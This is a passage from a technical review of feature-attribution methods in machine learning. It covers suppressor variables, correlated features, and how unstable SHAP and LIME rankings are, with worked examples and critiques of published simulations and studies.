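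- **Shared noise.** The 64-pixel benchmark has a distractor designed to create suppressors. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda subtracted the average of all good channels from each recording, a standard step that removes noise common to every channel. They also chose the channels for the signal without regard to their position, so the signal and the noise overlapped only by chance.
- **Scoring.** The AUROC compares every signal pixel with every other pixel, while a top-ten list ignores moderate scores on most channels. When nearly all the channels carry a signal, there are also few left to produce a false positive.

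Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda didn't test these explanations separately, and their data came from only one patient. The weights of the support vector machine matched the added signal best when it was strong and present on many channels. Those conditions may be unusual. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda report that in real recordings of this kind, the signal-to-noise ratio ranges from −4 to 10, and typically only 2% to 20% of channels respond to a particular kind of stimulus. They conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted as a guide to the signal, but that it isn't easy to tell whether a given dataset is one of those cases.

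### Patterns for non-linear models

The method that *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* proposes for extending activation patterns beyond linear models is called PatternLocal:

1. Use LIME, Kernel SHAP or the model's slope to get a linear approximation of the model near the input under study.
2. Take real training examples and give more weight to those close to the input.
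3. Calculate the linear approximation's output for each example.
4. Score each feature by its weighted covariance with that output, divided by the output's weighted variance plus a small penalty.

The paper illustrates the method with three features built from two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor d, all independent and centred on zero:

x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ − d

x₃ = d

The target is 1 if s₁ and s₂ have the same sign and −1 if they don't. The best classifier removes the distractor from both readings and multiplies the results, which gives (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂. At an input where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the slopes of this product are −1 for x₁, 2 for x₂ and 3 for x₃, so the distractor channel x₃ has the largest local weight. Multiplying these weights by the covariance matrix, as for an ordinary activation pattern, gives scores proportional to −1, 2 and 0.

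The derivation assumes that the features covary in the neighbourhood of the input as they do in the whole dataset. This is roughly true in a wide neighbourhood, but in a very narrow one the proximity weighting makes the features almost uncorrelated. The scores are then proportional to the local weights again, including the weight of 3 on the distractor. PatternLocal therefore needs a neighbourhood narrow enough for the linear approximation to hold but wide enough to preserve the correlations.

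The researchers tested PatternLocal on 40,000 artificial images of 64 × 64 pixels, in which the class depended on two shapes made of four blocks each. In one version, both shapes appeared in fixed places, and the class depended on whether they had the same sign (both brighter or both darker than the background). In another, a single shape moved and rotated, and its type determined the class. PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods in both versions. But when the shape moved and the background noise was correlated, simple edge-detection filters, which ignore the classifier, did as well or better. In the version with fixed shapes, increasing the share of correlated background noise worsened the other methods' results but not PatternLocal's.

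A harder test used 7,500 images based on brain scans of healthy adults, with artificial lesions added. A neural network learned to distinguish round lesions from irregular ones with over 90% accuracy. PatternLocal and LIME scored patches of neighbouring pixels instead of single pixels. The earth mover's distance in the table measures how far importance would have to move to match the true lesions, so lower is better. The right-hand columns include only scores above 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

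| Method | Distance, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Importance outside the lesions, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 54% |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 100% |

When all scores were counted, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and worse than every other method tested, including both edge filters. It had the smallest distance only after the researchers discarded the lower scores. They consider this comparison more realistic because people often look only at the most important regions. Even then, 83% of the importance PatternLocal assigned was outside the lesions, partly because the patches didn't follow the lesions' outlines. Integrated gradients put less importance outside on average, but its results varied greatly between images.

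These numbers probably overstate how well PatternLocal works. The researchers chose the methods' settings by comparing their explanations with the true lesions or shapes on a separate set of images. Someone explaining a real medical model couldn't do this, because they have no map of the features that truly matter. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, while LIME had one and several methods had none.

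### Inputs that matter only together

The three-feature example also raises a problem for the association criterion. The paper describes x₃ as having no predictive signal of its own, but the same is true of x₁ and x₂. Whatever the value of s₁, s₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so x₁ alone gives no information about whether their signs match. A method that strictly met the criterion would have to assign zero importance to all three features.

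Tasks of this kind are called exclusive-or tasks, because the target depends on whether two inputs differ. The earlier lamp with two switches is another example, and so are the images with two fixed shapes if the sign combinations are equally common. No pixel in those images is then associated with the class by itself, but the benchmark that tests attribution methods for false positives counts the pixels of both shapes as important, so it doesn't apply the criterion literally.

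*cc-Shapley* points out that interactions can create information that no single variable contains. The definition of importance could be widened to include any feature that is associated with the target once other features are known. That would include the two switches, but also the suppressor in the two-feature model, which is related to the class once x₁ is known.

No purely statistical rule can solve this in general. In one case, the lamp is on when its two switches are in different positions, and both positions are random. In another, the target is a one-bit message, x₂ is a random key, and x₁ is the encrypted bit, which is 1 when the message and the key differ. In both cases each variable is 0 or 1 equally often, and any two of them determine the third. The data are therefore identical, but the switches control the lamp while the key has no influence on the message.

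According to *Feature salience*, suppression occurs when the target and a feature unrelated to it both cause another feature. The key fits that description, but the switches don't. Telling them apart requires knowing what causes what. *cc-Shapley* argues that this knowledge is also necessary for measuring the importance of features that work together.

These examples depend on an exact balance. If one switch were up 60% of the time, the position of the other would be associated with the lamp. In real data, features that matter only together will often each have a weak association with the target individually, and so pass the criterion. But real suppressors often have a weak association too, as Wilming and colleagues acknowledge, so they would also pass. A criterion based only on whether any association exists is of little use for such data, because it doesn't specify how large each score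 should be.

### When a suppressor deserves a score

The other objection is that a suppressor matters to the model. The earlier two-feature model has an error rate of 3%. If someone replaces the x₂ sensor after deployment, and the new sensor's noise doesn't correlate with the noise in x₁, the error rate rises to 19%, compared with 13% for a model that never used x₂. Users can't see this risk in the activation pattern of x₂, which is zero, but they can see it in its permutation importance.

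Haufe and colleagues question whether a model "uses" such a feature at all, since in their example of x₁ = y − x₂ the output is independent of x₂. That is a reasonable objection to saying the model bases its decisions on x₂. But the sensor example shows that a model can depend on a feature even when its output is unrelated to that feature in the training data, so an engineer deciding which sensors to maintain needs a score that violates the association criterion.

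### The case for formal definitions

More broadly, Haufe and colleagues complain that researchers usually invent an attribution algorithm first and look for uses later. The paper that introduced LIME, for example, doesn't define which features would be correct to highlight, so the algorithm itself serves as the definition of importance. The usual tests don't supply a better definition. Many remove a supposedly important feature and check whether accuracy falls, so a method passes when it highlights a suppressor.

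Haufe and colleagues don't think human judgement is enough either. An expert may reject a correct explanation because the model has found a pattern that nobody knew about. They cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that people accepted an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

In a 2026 article in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, Haufe and colleagues propose that researchers first ask users what they need to know, then turn the answer into a formal problem, and only then design a method. Researchers would next analyze the method mathematically and test it on data with known answers, leaving qualities such as robustness until last. Different users would need different methods. A regulator might ask whether an applicant's sex unduly affects a hiring model, while a developer might want to find and delete unused features.

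One reply is that some attribution methods already have exact definitions, so a missing definition isn't always the problem. Marginal Shapley values, as Janzing and colleagues interpret them, fail the association criterion only because they measure how the model responds to its inputs. Most of the argument by Haufe and colleagues still holds, since they object mainly to using the scores for purposes they don't suit.

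A stronger reply challenges the claim that the association criterion is necessary for all the main uses of attribution, including scientific discovery. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention a disease that depends on a complex interaction between unknown genetic factors. If the interaction were an exclusive-or, no factor would be associated with the disease on its own, and a method that met the criterion would have to score every factor as zero.

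Another of those uses is finding ways to intervene, and the criterion can also exclude inputs that would work for this. Flipping either switch always changes the lamp, although neither switch's position on its own is associated with whether the lamp is on. But Haufe and colleagues are right that a large attribution doesn't justify intervening. A symptom can strongly affect a model's diagnosis, but treating the symptom may not affect the disease.

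Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that no formal check can establish that a definition captures what its users meant. They suggest developing definitions together with users and experts from several fields. In the exclusive-or task, for example, a criterion designed to exclude irrelevant pixels can also exclude the only two features that determine the target.

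## Simulations with known coefficients

In another kind of simulation, the experimenter generates the features and then computes the target from them, for example as 5x₁ − 3x₂ plus noise. The true coefficients, 5 and −3, are therefore known, and the experimenter judges a method by whether it ranks the features by the size of their coefficients.

This standard can disagree with the association criterion in both directions. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, give two examples with binary features x₁ and x₂. Both features are 0 in 40% of cases, both are 1 in another 40%, and they differ in the rest. If the target is x₁, its average is 0.2 when x₂ is 0 and 0.8 when x₂ is 1, so x₂ is strongly associated with the target although its coefficient is zero. If the target is 5x₁ − 3x₂, its average is 1 whether x₂ is 0 or 1, so x₂ has no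 association with the target although its coefficient is −3.

The coefficient standard therefore penalises a method for crediting a proxy, a feature that merely correlates with one that matters, and rewards it for crediting a suppressor. This suits someone who wants to recover the equation behind the data, but it is a poor test of methods designed for other purposes, such as conditional Shapley values, which credit proxies by design.

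Comparing a ranking with the true coefficients also doesn't test whether an attribution describes the fitted model. If the model relies on a proxy, an accurate description of it scores poorly. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen split the total error into a part caused by the fitted model differing from the truth and a part caused by estimating the model's scores on limited data. The comparison with true coefficients measures only the total.

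### Fifty features and four models

In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino reported an experiment of this kind in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff publish their own views. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, where the median absolute correlation was about 0.20 and a few pairs had stronger correlations. The target was a linear combination of the features plus noise.

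The researchers trained four models on each dataset: a linear regression, a random forest, a neural network and a gradient boosting model, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors. They ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, and repeated everything 500 times. They compared each ranking with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, near 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

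With independent features, rank agreement for the top ten features was close to 1 for every method. With correlated features, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative agreement. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, and features with little or no true importance moved up. For scale, moving the top feature of ten to last place while keeping the others in order lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.45.

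Cickovic and Serafino conclude that even mild correlation makes it harder to identify which features drive a model's behaviour. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because they compared the feature rankings with the equation that generated the data, not with the models' behaviour.

### Why would linear regression fail here?

The linear regression ought to do well in this experiment. The target really is a linear function of the features, and for a linear model SHAP and permutation importance essentially rank features by the size of their standardised weights. With that much data, the weights should be accurate. For standardised features, the standard error of a weight is approximately

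σ × √VIF / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n is the number of rows and VIF is the variance inflation factor. With many features, the factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variance that the other features predict. With 50,000 rows and σ = 1, the standard error of an uncorrelated feature's weight is 0.0045. For it to reach 0.1, the factor would have to be 500, which means that the other features predict 99.8% of the feature's variance. Alternatively, the factor could be 5 if the noise had a standard deviation of 10.

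Cickovic and Serafino call the range of 0.3 to 0.8 typical, which allows for exceptions, but their discussion doesn't single out linear regression as one. They disclose the size of the datasets, the linear form of the target and the pairwise correlations. They don't state how strong the noise was, whether the features had equal variances, or how they drew the coefficients. Several explanations are therefore possible:

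- **Near redundancy.** A median correlation of 0.20 doesn't rule this out. If all 50 features were random mixtures of the same 12 hidden factors, the median absolute correlation would be about 0.2, yet least squares couldn't determine the individual weights at all. A little separate noise in each feature would make the weights determinate but very imprecise.
- **Strong noise.** This would have to combine with redundancy, since the rankings for independent features were nearly perfect, assuming the noise was similar in both datasets.
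- **Different scales.** If the true ranking used raw coefficients and the correlated features had unequal variances, SHAP could disagree with it even for a perfectly fitted model.
- **Near ties.** If many coefficients were almost equal, small errors could reorder them.

Near redundancy would be a real effect of correlation, while a difference in scale would be a fault in the comparison. Readers could tell which explanation is right if the code or the fitted weights were published. Until then, the experiment is better evidence that rankings can go badly wrong under realistic-looking correlations than that a correlation of 0.20 is enough to cause such errors.

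### Irrelevant features in first place

For random forests, a smaller simulation shows exactly where the error comes from. Fröhlich and colleagues generated 1,000 examples with five bell-shaped features and the target

y = x₁ + x₂ + noise

so that x₃, x₄ and x₅ were irrelevant. They scored the features by mean decrease in impurity, a measure built into random forests that adds up how much the splits on each feature reduce the spread of the target. They averaged the scores over 1,000 runs. The true features came first when all five features were independent, and also when every pair had a correlation of 0.8. But when the correlation between x₁ and x₂ was only 0.5 and all the others stayed at 0.8, the irrelevant features came first.

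The covariances explain this. Each feature has a variance of 1, so the covariance of x₁ with the target is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. For x₃ it is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, because x₃ correlates strongly with both parts of the sum. Each split in a decision tree uses a single feature, so x₃ looks better than either true feature. The true features have the higher covariance only when the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is above 0.6. At a correlation of 0.8, for example, the covariance of x₁ with the target is 1.8.

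The forest loses little accuracy from this mistake because the three irrelevant features together explain 98% of the variance of x₁ + x₂, so checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem. Least squares would handle the same data well because it fits all the features together. By the standard-error formula, its estimates would be about 1 ± 0.15 for each true feature and 0 ± 0.11 for each irrelevant one, so it would nearly always rank the true features above the irrelevant ones.

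### Decorrelating by reweighting the examples

To correct the forest, Fröhlich and colleagues propose local sample weighting. Before the forest evaluates a split on a feature, the method gives each example the weight

P(feature's value) / P(feature's value, given the other features)

Common combinations of values get less weight and rare ones get more, which makes the feature independent of the others in the weighted data. Researchers use similar weights to estimate causal effects when treated and untreated patients differ.

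In the example with two binary features, cases where x₁ and x₂ agree get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and cases where they differ get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. All four combinations then have the same total weight. If the target is x₁, its weighted average is 0.5 whether x₂ is 0 or 1, so splitting on x₂ no longer seems useful.

The drawback is that the method relies heavily on a few rare examples. In the two-feature case, 100 weighted examples are only as informative as 64 unweighted ones by the usual formula for effective sample size, and stronger correlations reduce this number further. Users can therefore set a minimum effective sample size, which the method enforces by capping the largest weights. In a test on ten features, a lower minimum separated the true features from the irrelevant ones much better but made predictions slightly less accurate.

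Fröhlich and colleagues compared the weighted forest with an ordinary one in 168 settings, with 250 datasets for each. They used the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every true feature ranks above every irrelevant one. The hardest settings had two true features with a correlation of 0.4 and an irrelevant feature that correlated at 0.8 with both. For the sum of the two true features, with 100 features in total and little noise, the scores were:

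| Features | Examples | Ordinary forest | Weighted forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 500 | 0.417 | 0.547 |
| Continuous | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.656 |
| Three possible values | 500 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Three possible values | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.999 |

A ranking that puts one irrelevant feature first and the two true ones second and third scores 0.417. The ordinary forest apparently made this mistake in nearly every dataset, and ten times as much data didn't help. The weighted forest corrected it almost completely in one of the four cases, but only partly or not at all in the others. The two forests were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, with R² differing by at most 0.018 in any setting. When a rule had only one true feature, or two that were uncorrelated, both forests ranked the features almost perfectly.

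The weights depend on a model of how each feature relates to the others. For continuous features, Fröhlich and colleagues used linear regression with Gaussian errors, which suits the Gaussian features they generated. Real features with more complicated dependence would be harder to decorrelate.

### Disentangled Feature Importance

Instead of reweighting examples, one can replace the features. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, convert correlated features into independent ones, score those, and then translate the scores back:

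1. Find a transformation that turns the features into equally many independent ones while moving the data as little as possible. The mathematics of this is called optimal transport.
2. Score each new feature by how much the expected target still varies when all the other new features are known.
3. Credit each original feature with part of every new feature's score, in proportion to the square of how strongly the original responds to the new one.

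Take two standardised, bell-shaped features with a correlation of 0.8. The transformation gives independent features z₁ and z₂ such that

x₁ = 0.89z₁ + 0.45z₂

x₂ = 0.45z₁ + 0.89z₂

If the target is x₁, then z₁ scores 0.89² = 0.8 and z₂ scores 0.45² = 0.2. Translating back gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for x₁ and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 for x₂. The scores add up to 1, the variance of the target.

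Leave-one-out importance, the loss of accuracy when a feature is dropped and the model refitted, treats x₂ differently. The table works out both measures by hand for this example, along with the conditional Shapley value of the variance explained:

| Score | x₁ at ρ = 0.2 | x₂ at ρ = 0.2 | x₁ at ρ = 0.8 | x₂ at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared coefficient | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.96 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
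| Shapley | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Disentangled | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

At ρ = 0.2, all the scores are close to the squared coefficients. At ρ = 0.8, each method can produce a wrong ranking. If the target also includes an independent feature x₃ with a coefficient of 0.7, all three methods score x₃ at 0.7² = 0.49, and leave-one-out ranks it above x₁, whose true coefficient is larger. If the coefficient of x₃ is 0.5, its score is 0.25, and the other two methods rank the irrelevant x₂ above it.

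Shapley and disentangled importance are always the same for a linear target with normally distributed features that correlate only in pairs, but they can differ when three or more features correlate with one another.

Du and colleagues want to credit every feature that carries the signal, not to recover coefficients, and they warn that a high score doesn't make a feature indispensable. They recommend leave-one-out for choosing which features to keep, but argue that it can miss the signal altogether. Suppose the target is u² plus noise, and the two features are u and u². Dropping either one doesn't worsen the predictions because the other is enough, so leave-one-out scores both zero.

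Disentangled importance gives both u and u² a positive score, but the scores can exceed the variance to be explained. If u is bell-shaped and u² is standardised, that variance is 1, yet u² scores 2 and u scores 1. The scores also depend on the choice of transformation. In one example by Du and colleagues, two identical columns each get credit for the entire signal, while the formula for bell-shaped features gives each about half as their correlation approaches 1. They acknowledge that a different transformation changes what the method measures, so a score can be interpreted only if the transformation is known.

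### Several answer keys for the same data

A fairer comparison checks each method against its own set of correct answers. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen do this to test tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and then predict on a new table from labelled examples, without further training. Their simulated features include pairs in which one feature affects the target and the other is a proxy, and pairs that affect the target only through their average. The remaining 60% of features are irrelevant.

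For a linear target and a correlation of 0.9 within each pair, the formulas in the study give these values:

| Feature | In the equation | Predictive value alone | Value added to the rest | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True feature | Yes | 1 | 0.19 | 0.595 |
| Its proxy | No | 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Each feature in an averaged pair | Yes | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.475 |

A method that gives the proxy 0.81 is right by one answer key and wrong by two others.

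Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used 200 or 1,000 examples, 10 or 50 features, correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within pairs, and four kinds of rule. That makes 48 scenarios, with 50 datasets in each. They tested two tabular foundation models, three versions of gradient-boosted trees and an elastic net. The average rank correlations between the leave-one-out scores and the true added value, with the irrelevant features left out, were:

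| Rule | Foundation models | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.92–0.93 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.93 |
| Threshold | 0.91–0.92 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.91 |
| Other nonlinear | 0.81–0.82 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.21 |
| Interactions only | 0.73–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 | −0.08 |

The elastic net matched or beat every other model on the linear rule but failed on the last two rules because it fits only linear relationships. The importance method was the same for every model, so the model was the main source of error in these cases.

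The foundation models had a clearer lead when importance meant how well a feature predicts the outcome by itself. This may partly reflect the test setup, because the boosted trees reused settings chosen for the full set of features even when they had only one. The foundation models and the boosted trees did about equally well on Shapley importance, which the researchers tested only with ten features. The Shapley calculations used the true distribution of the features, which an analyst with real data would have to estimate.

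Most of these rank correlations are higher than the medians in the Bank Underground experiment, but the designs differ too much for a direct comparison. Here, each feature could correlate with at most one other.

### When spreading the credit counts as success

Whether a new method appears to work can also depend on which values are treated as correct. *Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of Kernel SHAP for correlated features. It assumes the features follow a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution and replaces unknown features with their expected values given the known ones. It also samples fewer coalitions of highly correlated features, then reweights the results to correct for this. Because of the reweighting, the sampling can change how noisy the values are, but not what they converge to with enough samples. Any lasting change in how credit is divided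 among the features therefore comes from how the method fills in the unknown ones.

El Hamdi and colleagues tested it with boosted trees on two simulated datasets:

- The first had 1,000 examples and ten features, of which x₁ to x₄ were near copies with correlations above 0.99. The target depended only on the sign of x₁.
- The second had 2,000 examples and 15 features, with correlations of about 0.85 to 0.90 along a chain from x₁ to x₅. The target was the sign of the sum of those five.

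On both datasets, Corr-SHAP spread the credit over the correlated features more evenly than the other methods did, which El Hamdi and colleagues count as a success. By the coefficient standard, the even spread is right for the second dataset but wrong for the first, where three of the four credited features don't appear in the rule. One could defend the first result by saying that all four features contain nearly the same information, but that is a different standard, and it can't show that concentrating the credit on x₁ is a mistake.

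The numerical results don't show which method is more accurate. The median ratio of Corr-SHAP's values to Kernel SHAP's was 1.00 on both simulated datasets and on two medical ones. The corresponding ratios to Leverage SHAP, another fast approximation, were 0.54 and 0.72 on the simulated data. Two methods can produce scores of the same typical size but assign them to different features. A comparison with exact Shapley values, which can feasibly be computed for ten features, would have been a better test of accuracy.

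### Scoring groups of features

An analyst can avoid dividing credit among correlated features by grouping them and giving each group a single score. To get the score, the analyst can drop all the group's members at once, shuffle them together or add up their SHAP values. Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting explanations for groups such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, although they don't report testing this approach.

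In the earlier example, where the target is x₁ + 0.5x₃ and x₂ is a proxy for x₁, leave-one-out, Shapley and disentangled importance agree once x₁ and x₂ are grouped. All three give the group a score of 1 and x₃ a score of 0.25, whatever the correlation between x₁ and x₂. Duplicate columns also don't cause a problem when grouped, because their combined credit doesn't depend on how the model splits the weight between them. Shuffling a group as a block preserves the combinations within it, so if age, schooling and experience are grouped, shuffling them won't create a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience.

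Grouping can help even with suppressors. In the heartbeat example, the two sensors' SHAP values of 2 and −2 add up to 0, which is correct because there was no brain signal at that moment. This works only if the analyst adds the signed values for each prediction before averaging the absolute values of these sums over many predictions.

A group score doesn't show which feature in the group matters. In the random-forest simulation, all five features belong to one correlated block, so grouping them would avoid the wrong ranking but wouldn't separate the true features from the irrelevant ones. An auditor who needs to know whether a lender's model uses postcode or income can't tell from a combined score for the two. Effects within a group can also cancel. If the target is x₁ − x₂, and the two features have unit variance and a correlation of 0.8, the group explains a variance of only 0.4, compared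 with 3.6 for x₁ + x₂, although the coefficients are the same size.

Someone also has to choose the groups, which Cickovic and Serafino note can become a research task when many features correlate. Correlations between groups cause the same problems as correlations between features. In a dataset like theirs, where the typical pair of features is weakly but noticeably correlated, forming nearly independent groups may require putting most of the features in one group.

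## Real datasets: retrained models and removed features

Real datasets don't come with a correct feature ranking to check against, so researchers measure how much rankings disagree. They train several models on the same task, retrain one model with a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), or remove features and retrain. Then they compare the rankings.

Disagreement between rankings is weaker evidence than an error against a known answer. Two different rankings may each describe their own model correctly, although at most one can be the right order for the outcome. Rankings can also change for reasons unrelated to correlation. Agreement is weak evidence too, because a ranking can be reproducible and wrong. In one of the earlier simulations, a random forest apparently ranked an irrelevant feature first in nearly every dataset.

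### Four kinds of model, one group of patients

Salih and colleagues took data on 1,500 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and trained four models to tell those who had had a heart attack from those who had not. The models were a decision tree, a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a gradient boosting model. All four used the same ten features and had comparable accuracy.

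SHAP ranked body mass index third for the gradient boosting model, seventh for the support vector machine and last for the other two. The ranks of alcohol consumption and waist–hip ratio also varied between models. Salih and colleagues write that the models agreed on the top three features, but body mass index was in the top three for only one of them. In LIME's explanations for a single person, alcohol consumption counted towards a heart attack in two of the models and against it in the other two.

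The researchers conclude that both the choice of model and collinearity strongly affect SHAP and LIME. Their comparison supports only the claim about the model, because they changed the model but not the correlations. Different kinds of model can rank features differently even when the features are independent. For example, if both very low and very high body mass index raised the risk, a tree could fit that curve but a plain logistic regression could not. To isolate collinearity, they would have needed a comparison dataset with the correlations removed, or evidence that the correlated features changed rank more than the others. The test set of 300 people is also too small to rule out real differences in quality between the models, because the standard error at an accuracy of 80% is 2.3 percentage points.

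### Removing the top feature

Their second example comes closer to testing dependence. They trained the same four kinds of model on 22 features from 500 airline passengers, half of whom were satisfied with their flight. They then repeatedly removed the top feature and retrained the model, and used the Normalized Movement Rate to measure how much the order of the remaining features changed. A lower rate means a more stable order.

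| Model | Accuracy | Top three features by SHAP | Movement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.91 | Wifi, type of travel, online boarding | 0.231 |
| Logistic regression | 0.85 | Class, online boarding, cleanliness | 0.275 |
| Decision tree | 0.84 | Online boarding, wifi, type of travel | 0.445 |
| Support vector machine | 0.86 | Class, online boarding, type of travel | 0.273 |

If two features contain the same information and a model uses only one, removing that one should make the other rise in importance. The movement rate reflects this change, but it also reflects ordinary retraining noise. A decision tree trained on 400 passengers can change a lot from retraining alone, which may be why its rate is the highest. A rate for uncorrelated features would have shown how much movement to expect without redundancy.

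A related method, Modified Index Position, uses the same removals to reorder the list of features. For the gradient boosting model, it moved ease of online booking from fifteenth place to fifth. This may well be an improvement, since online booking could share information with online boarding, but there is no known correct ranking to check it against.

### Detecting attacks on a network

In *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) also changed the random seed. They trained decision trees, ridge classifiers and small neural networks to recognise attacks in two network traffic datasets. One came from a 5G test network and had 1.2 million records and 91 features. The other, which they call UDBLag, had about 674,000 records and 77 features.

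On the 5G data, the decision trees and ridge classifiers had the same top two features regardless of the seed. On UDBLag, the top features changed with the seed and the importance method. Subasi and colleagues report applying three methods to decision trees with two seeds, and a different feature came first in each of the six rankings. The trees were extremely accurate on both datasets, so high accuracy did not guarantee a stable ranking.

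Accuracy can mislead here because only 0.6% of the UDBLag records are harmless traffic. A program that labelled every record an attack would be right 99.4% of the time. One neural network trained on three top-ranked features was 99.8% accurate but mistook 131 of 635 harmless records for attacks. Subasi and colleagues therefore prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which depends on performance in both classes and is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing. Two equally accurate models may not be equally good on unbalanced data, and if they aren't, a difference between their feature rankings is less surprising.

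They also tested whether top features transfer. They trained a new decision tree on only the three highest-ranked features from one model and method, and called the set transferable if the tree's coefficient reached 0.95. Only one of five sets passed on the 5G data, and four of eleven passed on UDBLag. They read this as further evidence of inconsistency. Redundancy could also explain it, since three features can each deserve a high score and still make a poor set if they are near copies of one another. The test measures how well the features predict together, which a ranking of single features isn't designed to show.

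To test the effect of correlation, they looked for features with a correlation of at least 0.95 with another, removed correlated features and ranked the rest again. They conclude that strong correlations are a source of inconsistent rankings, as are the model's settings and the training algorithm. But the UDBLag rankings already changed with the seed, so a different ranking after removal does not by itself show that correlation was responsible. To separate the two effects, one would compare the change after removal with the usual change between seeds.

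### A short impossibility proof

A change in the order of two features' importance between equally accurate models is a ranking flip. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, prove that no single ranking can deal with flips in a fully satisfactory way. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's importance score for j is higher.
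- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it has no ties.

Suppose model A gives j the higher score and model B gives k the higher score. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say j. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j first for model B, so it is not faithful to B. Putting k first would instead make a stable ranking unfaithful to A.

The proof is correct, and it uses nothing about SHAP, correlation or accuracy. It depends entirely on the premise that good models rank the features in different orders. Caraker and colleagues show one situation where this premise must hold. If two features are interchangeable in the data, so that swapping their columns leaves all the probabilities the same, then the models 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ and 0.4x₁ + 0.5x₂ have exactly the same expected error but rank the features in opposite orders.

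This argument doesn't need correlation either. Two independent features with equal effects can also be swapped, although Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as a way to escape the theorem. What correlation does is make flips more likely between features that differ somewhat in importance, because it makes it harder for the data to determine how a model divides the credit. Their formula for the chance that one model orders a pair against the average of many models is

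Φ(−gap / noise)

where the gap is the difference between the two features' average scores, the noise is the standard deviation of that difference across models, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If the gap equals the noise, the chance is 16%. If it is twice the noise, the chance is 2%. Across 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, the formula worked well when the gap was more than half the noise. For closer pairs it predicted 40% on average and the observed rate was 18%.

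### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models with XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, on a breast cancer dataset with 569 samples and 30 features. Two of the features, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order by SHAP importance differed in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, changed order in only 2% of comparisons because one feature was clearly more important.

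Some of the flips came from how the researchers ran the experiment. Each model had its own test set, so SHAP explained different patients each time. With one fixed test set, the number of pairs that flipped more than 10% of the time fell from 162 to 102 out of 435. When the researchers also turned off the random sampling of rows and columns, XGBoost gave the same ranking for every seed. Flips returned when they trained the models on different subsets of the rows.

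Neural networks were less stable, with 380 of the 435 pairs flipping more than 10% of the time. To test whether Kernel SHAP's sampling caused this, the researchers explained a single network 20 times, using different background rows each time. Only 47 pairs flipped that often with 50 background rows, and 18 with 200. So most of the instability came from differences between the networks.

The survey of 77 public datasets is the paper's main evidence of how common the problem is. For each dataset, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds and examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair, the less common order of importance appeared in at least three of the 20 models (more than 10%). They found that 52 datasets, or 68%, were unstable. When they repeated the analysis on eight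 datasets with three different model settings, between 50% and 75% were unstable.

The survey counted a dataset as unstable if even one pair of features flipped, including two near the bottom of the list. It did not measure how often the most important feature changed, though the paper's introduction says this happened in 68% of datasets. Datasets with more features were also more likely to count as unstable because they had more pairs to check. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. Because the survey left out uncorrelated pairs, it can't show how many of the flips were due to correlation.

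Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound. If the less common order of a pair has a true rate of 10%, it would appear in at least three of 20 models, and so be counted, only 32% of the time. The survey therefore misses many borderline cases. But a pair with a true rate of 5% would still have a 7.5% chance of being counted, and in a dataset with 30 such pairs, the chance of counting at least one would be 90% if they varied independently. The survey is good evidence that some flips are common in this kind of model, but much weaker evidence about how often they change the conclusions people would draw.

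In a section called a replication study, the researchers compare published rankings of the breast cancer features with their own 50 models. They report no independent replication of the survey, and this comparison isn't one. Their code is public, so others could repeat the survey.

### Results that depend on modelling assumptions

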